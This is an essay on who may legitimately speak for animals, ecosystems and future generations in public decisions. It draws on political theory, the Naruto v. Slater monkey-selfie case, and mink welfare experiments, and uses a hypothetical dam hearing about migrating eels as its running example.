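# Speaking for animals, ecosystems and future generations: human advocates and shared basic needs

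## What is the problem with speaking for those who cannot speak?

Governments, companies and courts often make decisions that affect animals, ecosystems and future generations (people who do not yet exist), none of which can vote, give evidence or complain. Their interests enter a decision only if a living person works out what those interests are and argues for them. An advocate is a person or body that speaks in a decision for a being that cannot take part in it. The advocate problem is that such a being can neither authorise its advocate nor correct the advocate's mistakes. Most of the literature, which spans political theory, ethics and law, discusses the matter as "speaking for nature" or as proxy representation.

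At a public hearing on a proposed dam, the company that wants to build it and the farmers whose land it would flood can speak for themselves. The dam would also block eels migrating between the river and the sea, and change the river's floods and silt. People living in the valley in 2100 would inherit the electricity and an ageing dam. People living there 10,000 years from now would inherit whatever remained, possibly a valley without eels. A fisheries biologist might speak for the eels and a conservation trust for the river. A planning official might say something about 2100, but quite possibly nobody would mention the later group. None of these absent parties chose a speaker, and the eels cannot correct a biologist who is wrong about what they need.

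### What representation ordinarily involves

Discussions of representation usually start from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's book *The Concept of Representation* (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, her simplest definition is that to represent is to "make present again". This involves a principal, who needs representing, and an agent, who acts in the principal's name. Their relation depends on authorisation, by which the principal gives the agent the right to act for them, and accountability, which is the principal's power to question, correct or dismiss the agent afterwards. An election provides both, since voters choose a member of parliament and can later vote that member out.

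Neither settles how the member should behave once in office, which has long been disputed. A delegate follows the constituents' expressed preferences, while a trustee follows his or her own judgement of what is best, as Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that he would. Pitkin took neither side, holding that a representative must act in the principal's interest and also stay responsive to the principal's wishes. Those wishes need not amount to instructions, but they "must be potentially there and potentially relevant". She also required that the represented party be "conceived as capable of action and judgment".

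This causes trouble at the dam hearing. Nobody can be a delegate for eels, because eels give no instructions. A trustee needs none, so trusteeship seems a better fit, but the voters of Bristol could refuse to re-elect Burke, and eels have no such control over a trustee. On a strict reading of Pitkin's condition, an eel or a river can have a caretaker but not a representative. The people of 2100 will be able to judge the decision, but only after the dam has been built.

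Later theorists have relaxed Pitkin's account. Wendy Salkin, whose 2024 work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, argues that an audience can make someone an informal representative simply by treating them as one. If the chair of the hearing asks the biologist what the eels need, the biologist now speaks for the eels in that room. Salkin adds that this is not authorisation. It explains how an advocate comes to speak for the eels, but it gives the eels no control over how the advocate uses that role. Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, points out that an agent who already wants what the principal wants needs less policing. But in her model the principal selects the agent, and eels cannot select even their most devoted advocates.

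### Why the absent should count at all

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). It is the usual answer to a sceptic who says that the hearing is for people who can attend it. The idea goes back to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, that what touches all must have the approval of all. The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he almost immediately began to worry about it. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people in his country should vote in United States elections because of what those elections did to it.

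Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, accepts implications of that sort. In his version, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them. If that is the test, it is hard to see why someone's date of birth should matter, so people living downstream in 10,000 years are included along with those living in 2100. Including eels requires a further argument, because the principle as Dahl wrote it is about people. It extends to animals only if the reason for including people is that a decision can damage their interests, which animals also have.

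However, the principle promises influence, which the absent cannot exercise. Fung and Gray allow for this by recognising passive influence as well as active influence, such as voting, speaking or marching. Influence is passive when background laws require decision makers to review how a decision will affect the interests at stake. They call this weaker than a vote, but it is the only kind of influence eels can have.

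Critics of the principle most readily accept that the interests of the absent should be considered. Laura Valentini denies that being affected can settle who belongs in a decision-making body, but she still holds that decision makers should take affected interests into account "pretty much across the board". Anna Stilz objects that votes protect important interests poorly, since a minority such as the Navajo in the United States can be outvoted. A voting seat for the eels would have the same weakness, and a fixed legal minimum for the river's flow might do more for them. The case for considering the absent is therefore much stronger than the case for giving them a vote.

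The all-subjected principle, a narrower rival to the all-affected principle, gives a say only to those whom the law binds, so it would seem to leave out eels and rivers. But Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best account of what it is to be subject to the law faces serious difficulties, and that the best remedy may be to treat the all-subjected principle as one part of the all-affected principle.

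Some supporters of the wider principle want those with more at stake to have more influence. That would help the eels, who might lose everything while a household saves a little on its electricity bill, but a human would have to estimate how much an eel has to lose. This reasoning also has no force by itself in a real hearing. *The Four‐Branches Model of Government* (Tremmel, 2021) opens with a quotation that makes this point: "The nonexistent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless."

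### Which beings can have a representative

A dam affects boulders too, but nobody thinks boulders need a spokesman. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1974) argued in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* that the beings that can have rights are exactly those that have, or can have, interests. He gave two reasons. First, a holder of rights must be capable of being represented, and something without interests cannot be. Second, a holder of rights must be able to benefit in its own person, and something without interests has no good of its own to advance. People may have a duty to maintain the Taj Mahal, for example, but they do so for the sake of those who value it, and the person in charge is only a custodian.

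Feinberg then faced the objection that an animal cannot hire anyone. He distinguished two kinds of agent. A mouthpiece only passes on instructions, and no animal can use a human being that way. An expert, such as a lawyer or trustee, exercises judgement on the principal's behalf, which may require almost nothing of the principal. A dog cannot redirect its lawyer, cancel the arrangement or waive a right, as a human client normally can, but courts also impose attorneys on unwilling defendants, and trustees act for small children who have consented to nothing. Feinberg concluded that speaking for an animal without its consent might be unwise but was certainly not incoherent. His argument shows that the eels can have an advocate, but leaves open whether the biologist at the hearing is a legitimate one.

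Under Feinberg's rule, future people at the dam clearly qualify, the river does not, and the eel is a doubtful case. He ascribed interests to "many of the higher animals at least", because they have appetites and rudimentary purposes, but he was much less sure about the lower orders. The river is excluded because he counted a natural wilderness as a mere thing. He also excluded species, writing that individual elephants can have interests but the species elephant cannot. Future people qualify because, whoever they turn out to be, they will want living space, fertile soil and fresh air, which present acts can spoil. Feinberg compared them to shadowy figures in the distance, at whom we may not throw bombs just because we don't know their names. His own examples lay about five centuries off. The reasoning requires only that there will be people, though the further off they are, the less we can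 presumably say about them safely.

Whether the river has interests depends largely on what an interest is. Feinberg defined interests in terms of desires and aims, which require something like belief, so his definition excludes anything without a mind. In a wider sense, an interest is whatever makes a being's life or condition go better, whether or not the being prefers it. It is at least arguable that the river has interests in this sense, but that needs separate discussion.

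### Preference, interest and need

Suppose an eel swimming downstream meets two channels and takes the faster one, which leads into a dam's turbines. A preference is what an animal would choose among the options open to it, so the eel prefers the fast channel. Its interest lies in the slow channel, which would get it past the dam alive. An advocate who reported only the eel's preference would therefore support the route into the turbines. The eel also has a basic need for oxygen in the water, because without oxygen it will suffer serious harm whatever else it wants.

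Feinberg noticed that "need" can mean two things. To say that something needs X may mean only that it cannot perform some function without X, or it may mean that going without X would harm the thing itself. A car needs petrol only in the first sense, because an empty tank doesn't harm it. When the conservation trust tells the hearing that the river needs its spring flood, the claim is plainly true in the first sense. The trust wants the panel to accept it in the second sense, but for that it must argue that losing the flood would harm the river itself.

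The difference between preferences and interests also reopens the debate about delegates and trustees, because a delegate carries preferences and a trustee serves interests. Pitkin held that interests may be subjective, based on what people want, or objective, based on what is good for them whether or not they want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that scholars still haven't agreed on a workable understanding of interests, so political scientists have tended to rely on the preferences that constituents express. The people of 2100 cannot express preferences yet, so their advocate has to argue from interests even though scholars still dispute what interests are.

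### What is missing, and what is left

The British philosopher John O'Neill drew these difficulties together in *Representing people, representing nature, representing the world* (2001), while writing about small deliberative bodies such as citizens' juries, where a handful of people discuss a public question on behalf of many more. In later teaching notes for Lancaster University, he asks whom a retired manual worker on a citizens' jury about a wet fen is supposed to represent. No group authorised the worker or can dismiss him. Such juries rely instead on presence, which means having someone of the relevant sort in the room. Presence has some value, because he can tell the other jurors if they have odd ideas about retired manual workers.

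Nonhumans and future generations cannot authorise their representatives, hold them to account or be present themselves, and no reform of the jury could change this. O'Neill argued that the only remaining basis for speaking for them is a claim to knowledge, coupled with care. The biologist may speak for the eels only because she knows about eels and cares what happens to them.

This argument by elimination is only as good as its list of things eliminated, and several writers have tried to add to the list or to rely more heavily on knowledge and care. But the list is not arbitrary. Human constituents ordinarily use the three missing items to protect themselves against the people who speak for them, and history suggests why they wanted that protection. According to the Lancaster University notes, husbands once claimed to represent their wives and masters their servants. The Whigs used the doctrine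 of "virtual representation" to resist extending the vote. In 1792, Burke defined virtual representation as resting on a communion of interests and a sympathy of feeling between those who act and those in whose name they act, even though the latter did not choose them. He denied that it covered the Catholics of Ireland, because nobody who shared their interests had actual representation. Eels are in a similar position, since people who want cheap electricity do not share their interest in an open river and would make poor representatives by Burke's test.

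Claims to know what nature needs also give advocates power over people who can speak for themselves. The notes describe how the Karnataka Forest Department moved to evict 6,000 tribal people from their forests in India's Nagarhole National Park because they competed with tigers for game. Anyone speaking for the tigers there was sure to be heard. It is also often unclear which "nature" an expert is speaking for. Suppose the dam company offers to trap eels and carry them past the dam by lorry. Someone speaking for the individual animals might object to the handling, while someone speaking for the species might welcome the scheme. A river ecologist might think both had overlooked the dam's effect on silt.

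The advocate problem therefore comes apart into four questions:

1. Who may speak, when the being concerned can choose nobody?
2. What can the advocate know about what the being wants or needs?
3. Is the advocate loyal to that being, or to an employer, a cause or a career?
4. Who corrects the advocate when the advocate is wrong?

An advocate can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. The company's biologist may know more about eels than anyone else in the hall, but is paid by the people who want the dam. The local angling club may fight hard for the eels, partly so its members can keep catching them. A statute could settle who is entitled to speak for the eels and still appoint someone who knows little about them.

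Correction is the hardest of the four to replace. When an elected member misjudges what the voters want, the voters complain, which takes them little effort. A mistake about eels shows up, if at all, as a lower count in a trap downstream, and somebody has to pay for the trap, read the number and persuade the company to act on it. A mistake about the people of 2100 may not be discovered until the advocate who made it is dead.

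## What entitles anyone to be their advocate?

O'Neill answered that an advocate for eels can rely only on knowledge of them and care for them. That gives the chair of the dam hearing a reason to listen to the fisheries biologist. It doesn't help the chair choose between the biologist and an angling club that knows and cares just as much about eels but asks for something different. Nor does it answer someone who thinks nobody is entitled to speak for eels at all.

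In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike the speaker or less privileged, and by what criteria anyone could judge. She was particularly concerned with academics, whose jobs entitle them to write about other people's needs and goals. She argued that the speaker's identity affects how an audience takes the words, and that privileged people who speak for the less privileged have often strengthened the oppression they meant to oppose.

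In *Representing Animals*, the lawyer Matthew Liebman extends the worry to animals. A lawyer may misdescribe the animal, and speaking for it may also reinforce its status as a creature that always needs a human to speak for it. But Liebman thinks advocates can't escape the problems of representation by declining to speak. If the biologist decides she has no right to speak for eels and leaves, the hearing continues without her and the turbines still kill the eels.

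This reply is stronger for eels than for people. A professor who speaks for factory workers may be taking a place that a worker could have filled, whereas an eel could never take the biologist's place. The biologist may still misjudge what eels need, or use the case for protecting eels against people who are already weak, as officials used tiger protection against the forest families of Nagarhole. These risks are reasons to choose advocates carefully rather than to have none.

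### Claims that an audience can refuse

The political theorist Michael Saward (2006), in *Representation*, argued that representing means making claims, which all sorts of people do all the time, elected or not. An audience may accept, dispute or ignore a claim. Saward divides each claim into five parts. At the dam hearing, the conservation trust is the maker, and it puts forward its ecologist as the subject, the one who stands for something. The object is the trust's picture of what the eels need, the referent is the actual eels in the river, and the audience is the panel.

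Most of the theory depends on the gap between the object, which is a picture of the represented, and the referent, which is the represented themselves. Even an ordinary constituency doesn't come with a list of its interests, so its member of parliament has to compose a picture of it. Saward says representatives have to "read in" interests and cannot simply "read off" what is already there. He complains that green theorists forget this when they write about listening to nature's signals, as if the listener only had to pay attention. A plan to dam the Franklin River in Tasmania caused a major dispute in the early 1980s. A former premier of the state called the river a "brown, leech-ridden ditch", while his opponents called the same river wild.

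Saward thinks the real river and eels limit what anyone can plausibly say about them, and he treats a strong scientific consensus as a strong sign that a description is valid.

Voters are usually both the people represented and the audience for a candidate's claim to represent them, so they can reject a candidate who misrepresents them. Eels are never part of the audience and can't reject a claim to represent them. Drawing on Saward's later work, the political theorist Mark Brown argues in *Speaking for Nature* that an audience's acceptance can make someone a representative, as when the United Nations accepts a dictatorship's envoy, but that the claim is democratically legitimate only if the represented accept it themselves. Since eels can't, Brown concludes that somebody else must be able to object on their behalf.

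*Rethinking representation* (Tanasescu 2014) relies on rival advocates to test each other's claims. Tanasescu imagines a breeder of sled dogs who says it is in a dog's interest to be tied to its doghouse when it isn't working. Someone else finds this preposterous and says the dog's interest is obviously to be free. Each can cite a body of knowledge, but Tanasescu thinks no amount of evidence could settle the dispute, because they really disagree about how people should relate to dogs. In his view, all anyone can do is keep the argument open and see which claims survive it.

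That seems too pessimistic about evidence. If tied dogs injured themselves straining at the chain, or slept soundly and ignored an open gate, reasonable people would change their minds at least somewhat. It also seems too optimistic about open argument, because a claim survives by persuading its audience. A panel of people who pay electricity bills may readily accept the company's account of eels. Saward explains well how somebody becomes an advocate, and rival claims catch some mistakes. But if entitlement required only an audience's acceptance, any advocate who convinced an audience would be entitled.

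### What would future people accept?

Future people cannot accept or reject anyone as their representative. Byskov and Hyams (2022), in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, weaken the requirement of acceptance rather than conclude that nobody can legitimately represent future people. They still require actual acceptance where it is possible, but otherwise apply a "hypothetical acceptance criterion", under which a legitimate representative must be willing and able to act in a way that future generations could reasonably be expected to approve of, if they had the chance.

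Anybody could claim to meet this requirement as it stands, so Byskov and Hyams derive two tests from it. One, the test of experience, requires a representative to have lived, to a reasonable degree, with the harmful effects of climate change or with the hazards it will worsen. Advisers can give a representative data, but not the knowledge of what it is like to lose a harvest or a home. Byskov and Hyams compare this to the reason men alone cannot properly represent women.

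To pass the test of motivation, representatives must be committed enough to represent future people fairly against the pressures of the present. Candidates can fake that commitment, so Byskov and Hyams suggest relying on psychology rather than promises. People tend to feel empathy for those going through something they have been through themselves, and empathy tends to make them help. Choosing representatives by their experience should therefore also select for motivation. Byskov and Hyams conclude that communities already suffering from climate change are the best representatives of future generations on climate policy.

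They answer three objections:

- **The living would lose out.** Byskov and Hyams reply that future people's likely approval decides only who speaks for them. The balance between generations belongs in the design of institutions, where representatives of both would have to reach a compromise on policy.
- **Communities in trouble will want quick relief.** They might, for example, support flood defences paid for with debt that later generations must repay. The reply is that the two groups' interests often coincide, since reducing inequality now also leaves later people less vulnerable, and that empathy will restrain the present victims.
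- **The worst-hit people live in particular countries.** Other countries might then have to bring in foreign representatives. Byskov and Hyams would choose representatives both nationally and internationally, and they point out that even rich countries have victims, such as those of the 2021 floods in Germany and Belgium.

The reply about quick relief is the weakest. The interests of present and future people often coincide, but future people most need a representative when they don't. The evidence on empathy doesn't solve this problem either. Some of the studies that Byskov and Hyams cite looked at empathy with rape victims, who are living people with a recognisable experience. Applying those findings to people who will be born in 2080 is a large inference. A family whose house has flooded may well feel most for neighbours whose houses flooded on the same night, and Byskov and Hyams note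 the objection that empathy encourages favouritism.

Voters sometimes choose charming frauds, and future people presumably would too. Byskov and Hyams allow that such a person might count as legitimate under their criterion, but say there would still be good reason to choose someone who would serve future people better. This is sensible, but it means that what would be good for future people is different from what they would accept, and matters at least as much.

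The criterion is also hard to extend to the distant future and to other species. At the dam hearing, it might favour someone who has lived below an ageing dam elsewhere, who would be a decent choice to speak for the people of 2100. But nobody has experience much like that of people 10,000 years from now, and nobody has experienced life as an eel. It is also unclear what an eel's hypothetical approval would mean, because a creature that could approve of a spokesman would be very different from an eel.

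### Deciding for a patient

Byskov and Hyams support their criterion with an analogy from medicine. When a patient cannot consent to treatment, a close relative may do so, but has to ask what the patient would have consented to. Byskov and Hyams then restate this as what the patient would consider to be in his or her best interests, which conflates two standards that can give different answers.

Substituted judgement means choosing what the patient would have chosen, while best interests means choosing what will be best for the patient. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions all her life arrives at a hospital unconscious and bleeding. Substituted judgement rules out a transfusion, but her best interests require one if they consist mainly in staying alive.

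Substituted judgement needs evidence of what the patient would have chosen, such as their faith, habits or past remarks, and even with it relatives quite often guess wrong. For a newborn with a heart defect, there is no such evidence. There is also no fact about what she would have chosen, so her parents and doctors can only ask what would be good for her.

An eel is in the same position as the baby. It has preferences about currents and water, which are evidence about what is good for it, but it has never formed a view about whether to build a dam. If the biologist announces that the eels "would have chosen" a fish pass, she has judged what is good for eels and attributed the judgement to them. The people of 2100 are a harder case, since they will eventually have views. But they have none yet, and what they come to value will depend partly on the decision itself, since a generation that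 grows up swimming in the reservoir may be very fond of it.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments of this type in general. Byskov and Hyams quote him as saying that if a proposal is fair and sensible, it adds nothing of substance to say that a person would have agreed to it. They stay neutral on whether he was right. His objection seems wrong for the Jehovah's Witness, whose real convictions can outweigh what everyone else thinks sensible. But it seems right for the eel and the baby, because they have no convictions on the matter and the argument rests entirely on what would be good for them.

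Of the two standards, then, only best interests fits a being that never formed a view. It also makes an advocate's claims easier to challenge. An advocate who says what she thinks is good for eels, and why, gives other people reasons they can dispute. She is harder to argue with if she reports what the eels would have wanted, though she knows no more about them.

### Guarding the vote

Dennis Thompson's *Representing Future Generations* (2010) responds to the same ignorance by proposing a role that requires the advocate to know less. Thompson wants to counter what he calls presentism, the tendency of democracies to favour the living over future people. Voters want benefits soon, and politicians want results before their terms end. Under his remedy, democratic trusteeship, the living would act as trustees of the democratic process so that future citizens keep competent control over their own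 collective decisions.

The modest version of this duty adapts John Locke's rule about taking land, and requires each generation to leave its successors at least as much capacity for collective decision making as it has. The more demanding version requires each generation to increase its successors' capacity as far as it can without reducing its own. Whether the people of 2100 prefer a reservoir or a river, they will need some way of deciding, so neither version requires anybody to predict their preference. Thompson argues that uncertainty about their wishes is itself a reason to protect their capacity to decide.

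Thompson doesn't want to put the trustees in parliament, because two reserved seats would carry little weight and giving environmentalists an extra vote to fill them would violate political equality. His model is the Tribune of the Plebs in the Roman Republic, an officer who stood outside ordinary politics and could veto laws on behalf of a class that otherwise had no representation. A modern equivalent might be an expert commission or an assembly of ordinary citizens. It could suspend a measure that seriously damaged future democratic capacities while judges reviewed the challenge. It could also make governments publish "posterity impact statements" to justify such damage. Thompson offers these powers as speculation.

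Thompson acknowledges that future citizens can't hold the trustees to account, because the trustees will be gone by the time those citizens arrive. The duties of the role would have to take the citizens' place. He draws hope from studies showing that a role can change the attitudes of the person who holds it, though he says only that this is "sometimes for the better".

This answer requires the least knowledge of any, which is a strength. A trustee at the dam hearing could object to a 200-year contract that stopped later governments from removing the dam. But the people of 2100 could have good elections in a valley with no eels, and it isn't obvious that Thompson's trustee would have grounds to object to that. The trustee could argue that losing the eels takes an option away from future voters, but almost every decision does that, so the trustee would again have to guess which options those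 voters will care about. The eels gain nothing directly, because they have no democratic capacity to protect.

### Appointed and self-appointed advocates

In *Representing animals in political processes*, the political theorist Svenja Ahlhaus distinguishes advocates authorised by a third party, such as animal welfare officers, from those who authorise themselves, such as activists. The biologist might be either, depending on whether a fisheries agency sent her or she came on her own initiative.

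Brown finds a defence of third-party appointment in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes noticed that a church, a hospital or a bridge cannot appoint anyone, but its owner or governor can appoint someone to act for it and look after its maintenance. He called this representation "by fiction". Brown suggests that in a democracy the public can appoint representatives for animals and ecosystems, and then hold those representatives to account. He answers O'Neill that the authorisation doesn't have to come from the nonhumans themselves. The Dutch Party for the Animals, which holds seats at every level of government, gets its authorisation from voters, and many neighbourhood councils in Los Angeles appoint a director of animal welfare.

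If advocates are appointed rather than self-appointed, somebody can dismiss a bad one, and somebody has the authority to settle disagreements between experts provisionally. Brown complains that self-appointed trustees of nature tend to treat compromise as failure because they believe they are stating objective interests. Other people then come to see them as one more interest group.

But whoever appoints the advocate has interests too. Hobbes gave the power to owners, so a company that traps eels might choose the eels' spokesman. Giving it to the public is better, though the public also has a competing interest in cheap electricity. Brown admits that his scheme falls short of full democratic legitimacy, because the animals still can't assess the people who speak for them. He replies that legitimacy belongs to a political system as a whole, which can include partisan protest groups if they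 draw attention to what others have left out. On that view, an appointed official and an uninvited campaigner are useful for different reasons, and a hearing is probably better with both.

### Naruto and his next friend

An American lawsuit shows how campaigners' aims can diverge from their client's. In 2011 the wildlife photographer David Slater left his camera unattended in a reserve on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. A crested macaque named Naruto allegedly used it to photograph himself. Slater published the pictures in a book that named him and his company as the copyright owners.

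In 2015 the animal rights organisation People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) and Antje Engelhardt sued for copyright infringement in the name of Naruto, a macaque, as his "next friends". A next friend brings a case for someone who can't bring it alone, usually a child, a mentally incompetent adult or a prisoner. Engelhardt had studied the macaques in his area for over a decade and, according to the complaint, had known Naruto since his birth. PETA claimed no history with him. The trial court dismissed the case, both appealed, and Engelhardt then withdrew.

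The oral argument in July 2017 went badly for PETA, which then settled with Slater. He agreed to give a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities that protect the habitat of Naruto and other crested macaques. PETA and the defendants asked the appeal court to drop the case and erase the trial court's ruling against Naruto, yet they told the judges that Naruto was not a party to the settlement. The judges refused to erase the ruling, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Brief of Amicus Curiae of CEI in Naruto v. Slater*. The institute, a free-market think tank, had opposed the request for reasons largely unrelated to the macaques.

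In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit said that a next friend must have a significant relationship with the party and be truly dedicated to that party's best interests. PETA failed because its relationship with Naruto was no closer than with any other animal. The court added that nobody could be an animal's next friend unless Congress expressly allowed it.

In a footnote, the judges wrote that PETA seemed to be using Naruto "as an unwitting pawn in its ideological goals". They wondered whether Naruto, if he could understand what PETA had done, might sue it for putting its own interests before his.

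The lack of a valid next friend didn't end the case. The judges had to accept that an animal can have standing under the Constitution because of an earlier decision about whales and dolphins, and they found that competent lawyers had protected Naruto's interests up to the oral argument. Naruto lost because the Copyright Act doesn't expressly allow animals to sue. Judge N. R. Smith agreed that the case must fail, but thought it should have ended as soon as PETA failed the next-friend test. He pointed out that the limits on next friends exist to keep out "uninvited meddlers".

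The judges were perhaps a little hard on the settlement. A macaque has no obvious use for a copyright, and money for his forest may have been the best anyone could have won for him. The attempt to erase an unfavourable ruling is harder to defend as a service to Naruto, since it mainly helped PETA's future lawsuits. The judges' own position was also awkward, because they criticised PETA for neglecting Naruto's interests but wrote elsewhere in the same opinion that animals "do not possess cognizable interests", meaning interests a court can recognise.

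In *Animal Plaintiffs*, Liebman (2023) rejects the court's broader conclusion and argues that animals already have legal rights that representatives can enforce. Even if he is right, someone still has to choose the representative. The relationship test would favor Engelhardt, who probably knew more about Naruto than anyone else in the case, but she was free to leave, and nobody was obliged to replace her.

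Naruto most needed someone with the power to question PETA before it settled. Federal courts must already consider whether a child or an incompetent adult in a lawsuit has adequate protection. A similar rule for animals could require a next friend to justify any settlement to a judge, who would also hear from a second advocate with no stake in the precedent.

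## How can an advocate find out what an animal wants or needs?

An advocate who argues from an animal's best interests has to find out what those interests are, and she can't ask the animal. Animal welfare scientists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with animals on farms and in laboratories and zoos. They watch what an animal chooses, measure how hard it will work to get it, and look for signs of distress when it goes without.

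The simplest method is a free choice test. A researcher gives an animal access to two or more things, lets it learn where each one is, and records which it goes to and how long it stays. She also swaps their positions, in case the animal favors one side. To find out which kind of bypass the eels will enter, the biologist at the dam hearing could build two kinds in a large tank and count the eels that enter each.

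A test like this ranks the options but doesn't show how much the animal cares. Somebody who always picks the chocolate biscuit may be content with a plain one. The result can also depend on how the researcher arranges the options. *To swim or not to swim* (Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, 2008), a review of research on farmed mink, describes an experiment in which the animals had to pass through a middle cage to get from their nest box to their food. When the middle cage held a water bath and there was no dry way round, they crossed less often and took longer to reach the food. They also scratched at the closed entrance to a dry tunnel. An advocate who had seen only this experiment would probably conclude that mink dislike water.

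### What mink will pay to swim

In a consumer-demand test, an animal has to work for each resource, such as by pressing a lever or pushing open a heavy door, and the researcher varies how much effort it takes. The reasoning comes from economics. People keep buying bread or rice when the price rises but cut back on luxuries, so the resources an animal keeps working for as the effort increases are presumably the ones that matter most to it.

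Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, used this method to settle an argument about fur farming. Farms then produced about 30 million mink pelts a year from animals kept in wire cages 90 centimetres long. Opponents said farmed mink must be frustrated, because wild mink patrol territories up to four kilometres long and dive for prey. Defenders replied that the farmed animals' good health and breeding success showed they had adapted.

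The study's manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes eight male and eight female mink that each lived alone in an ordinary farm cage connected to seven compartments. One compartment held a pool of water 1.5 metres long, half a metre wide and 20 centimetres deep. Five others held a raised platform, a box of hay to nest in, tennis balls and other toys, a plastic tunnel, and novel objects, such as traffic cones, that the researchers changed daily. The researchers left the seventh empty to find out how hard the mink would work just for extra space.

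Each compartment had a one-way door, and the researchers loaded it with weights from zero to 1.25 kg, keeping each weight in place for seven days. A mink could reach these things only by pushing through the doors, an arrangement known as a closed economy. Equipment recorded every visit for six weeks, which gave four measures of value:

- The reservation price is the highest price the animal pays to reach the resource.
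- Total expenditure is the effort it spends on the resource over a given time.
- Consumer surplus is the area under the demand curve, which plots visits against price. It estimates how much value the animal gets from the resource overall.
- Price elasticity is the slope of the same curve when both scales are logarithmic. If doubling the weight halves the visits, the slope is −1. If the visits don't change at all, the slope is zero and demand is perfectly inelastic.

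The pool came first on all four measures. Their agreement matters because each measure can mislead on its own. For example, mink often respond to a heavier door by visiting less often but staying longer, so a count of visits alone would make it look as if they had lost interest.

Accounts differ on how heavy the doors became. The manuscript gives a maximum of 1.25 kg, but *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues, 2025), an assessment for the European Food Safety Authority, reports weights of up to 3 kg. In the assessment, the heaviest door the mink would push averaged about 2.0 kg for the pool, 2.1 kg for food, and 1.3 kg each for toys and tunnels. These averages would be impossible with a limit of 1.25 kg. On these figures, the mink worked almost as hard to reach the pool as to reach food.

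Mason and her colleagues then shut seven male and seven female mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50.0 per cent when the mink had no food and by 33.8 per cent when they couldn't reach the pool. It didn't rise when they lost the hay box or the empty compartment, so the mink were apparently not just reacting to being shut out.

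The manuscript calls the responses to losing food and losing the pool indistinguishable, but a sample of 14 animals could easily miss a real difference. The t value it gives for the comparison, 2.47, is also odd, because it would normally count as a significant difference in a sample of that size. Still, cortisol rose significantly after the mink lost the pool, whether or not losing food was worse. A better reason for caution is that cortisol also helps to fuel activity, and the mink whose cortisol rose most without the pool tended to be those that became most active. Some of the rise may therefore come from running about, although an animal that runs about because it can't get to a pool may well be frustrated.

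### Does a mink need to swim?

Two fur-industry bodies funded a review of the later research by Vinke and colleagues, including Cooper, who had worked on the original study. The later results were much less clear-cut. When another team let mink press a lever for either a pool or a running wheel, the mink valued the two about equally. In a 2006 experiment that Mason helped to run, mink scrabbled to get back to their bath but showed no significant rise in cortisol, though another research group did find a rise. Individual mink also varied widely. In one study, 14 of 40 animals never entered the water, and in another the number of swims in 24 hours ranged from none to 177.

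Vinke and colleagues think that mink come to want to swim by trying it, and conclude that swimming is probably not an innate need. One piece of evidence is that nobody had reported mink making swimming movements without water, whereas hens go through the motions of dust bathing even without dust, which suggests that their urge is internal. Vinke and colleagues also found that mink that had never had a pool did not consistently show more stereotypies, the repeated, apparently pointless movements that often develop in barren cages.

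This conclusion is convenient for fur farmers, since it suggests that a mink won't miss a pool it has never seen. The funding is a reason to check the argument carefully, but there is real evidence for it. Nielsen and colleagues, who were working for a public authority, also found the studies of stereotypies inconsistent. In one study, mink with water spent 10 per cent of their active time on stereotypies, compared with 29 per cent for mink without it, but other studies found no difference. Nielsen and colleagues accept that mink will work hard to reach open water, but say it is unclear whether they need the swimming itself. Mink use a pool for only a few minutes a day, and much of its value seems to come from giving them something to explore.

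Mink that know about open water clearly want it, and they probably suffer at least briefly when they lose it. It is much less certain that open water is a basic need, but an advocate can object to the farm cages without proving that it is. Nielsen and colleagues concluded that those cages restrict mink's movement and exploration, and are too small and barren for anyone to prevent or substantially reduce this.

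### The Five Domains

Researchers have studied few animals as much as mink, so an advocate usually has to combine limited evidence of different kinds. She can organise it using the Five Domains model, which was developed in 1994 to judge how badly experiments affected animals. *The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) lists the domains as nutrition, physical environment, health, behavioural interactions (with surroundings, other animals and people) and mental state.

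The assessor collects evidence under the first four headings and cautiously infers the fifth, what the animal probably feels. For a farmed mink, she might record a good diet, a wire floor, a bitten tail and nothing to explore, and infer pain from the tail and boredom or frustration from the bare cage. Mellor and colleagues separate feelings such as thirst and breathlessness, which drive an animal to do what will keep it alive, from feelings such as loneliness and boredom, which reflect its situation. This distinction helps to answer the fur farmers' original defence, because a mink in excellent health, with plenty to eat, can still be badly off.

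New Zealand has required its animal ethics committees to use the model since 1997, and people have also used it to assess suffering in Canadian cruelty cases. It makes an assessor look beyond the obvious injury and lets others see how she reached her conclusion. However, it doesn't measure the animal's mental state, so two assessors could agree about the wire floor and the bitten tail and still disagree about how bored the mink is. Mellor and colleagues also see merit in using panels of experts, because the model covers so many kinds of animals and uses of them.

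The model also relies on hedonism, a disputed philosophical view. As *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model* points out, it treats an animal's welfare as a direct function of its feelings. Someone might think that a mink that never swims is missing part of a good mink life even if it feels no worse for it, but the model has no domain in which to record that loss.

### Where the evidence can mislead

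An animal can choose only among the options it is given. The 2001 mink study didn't include a running wheel, so it couldn't show that mink value a wheel as highly as a pool. At the dam hearing, the company could report an honest test in which eels preferred its new bypass to the old one, but that wouldn't show that they prefer the bypass to an open river. Whoever picks the options has a lot of control over the result, and that is usually the person who owns the cage or wants to build the dam.

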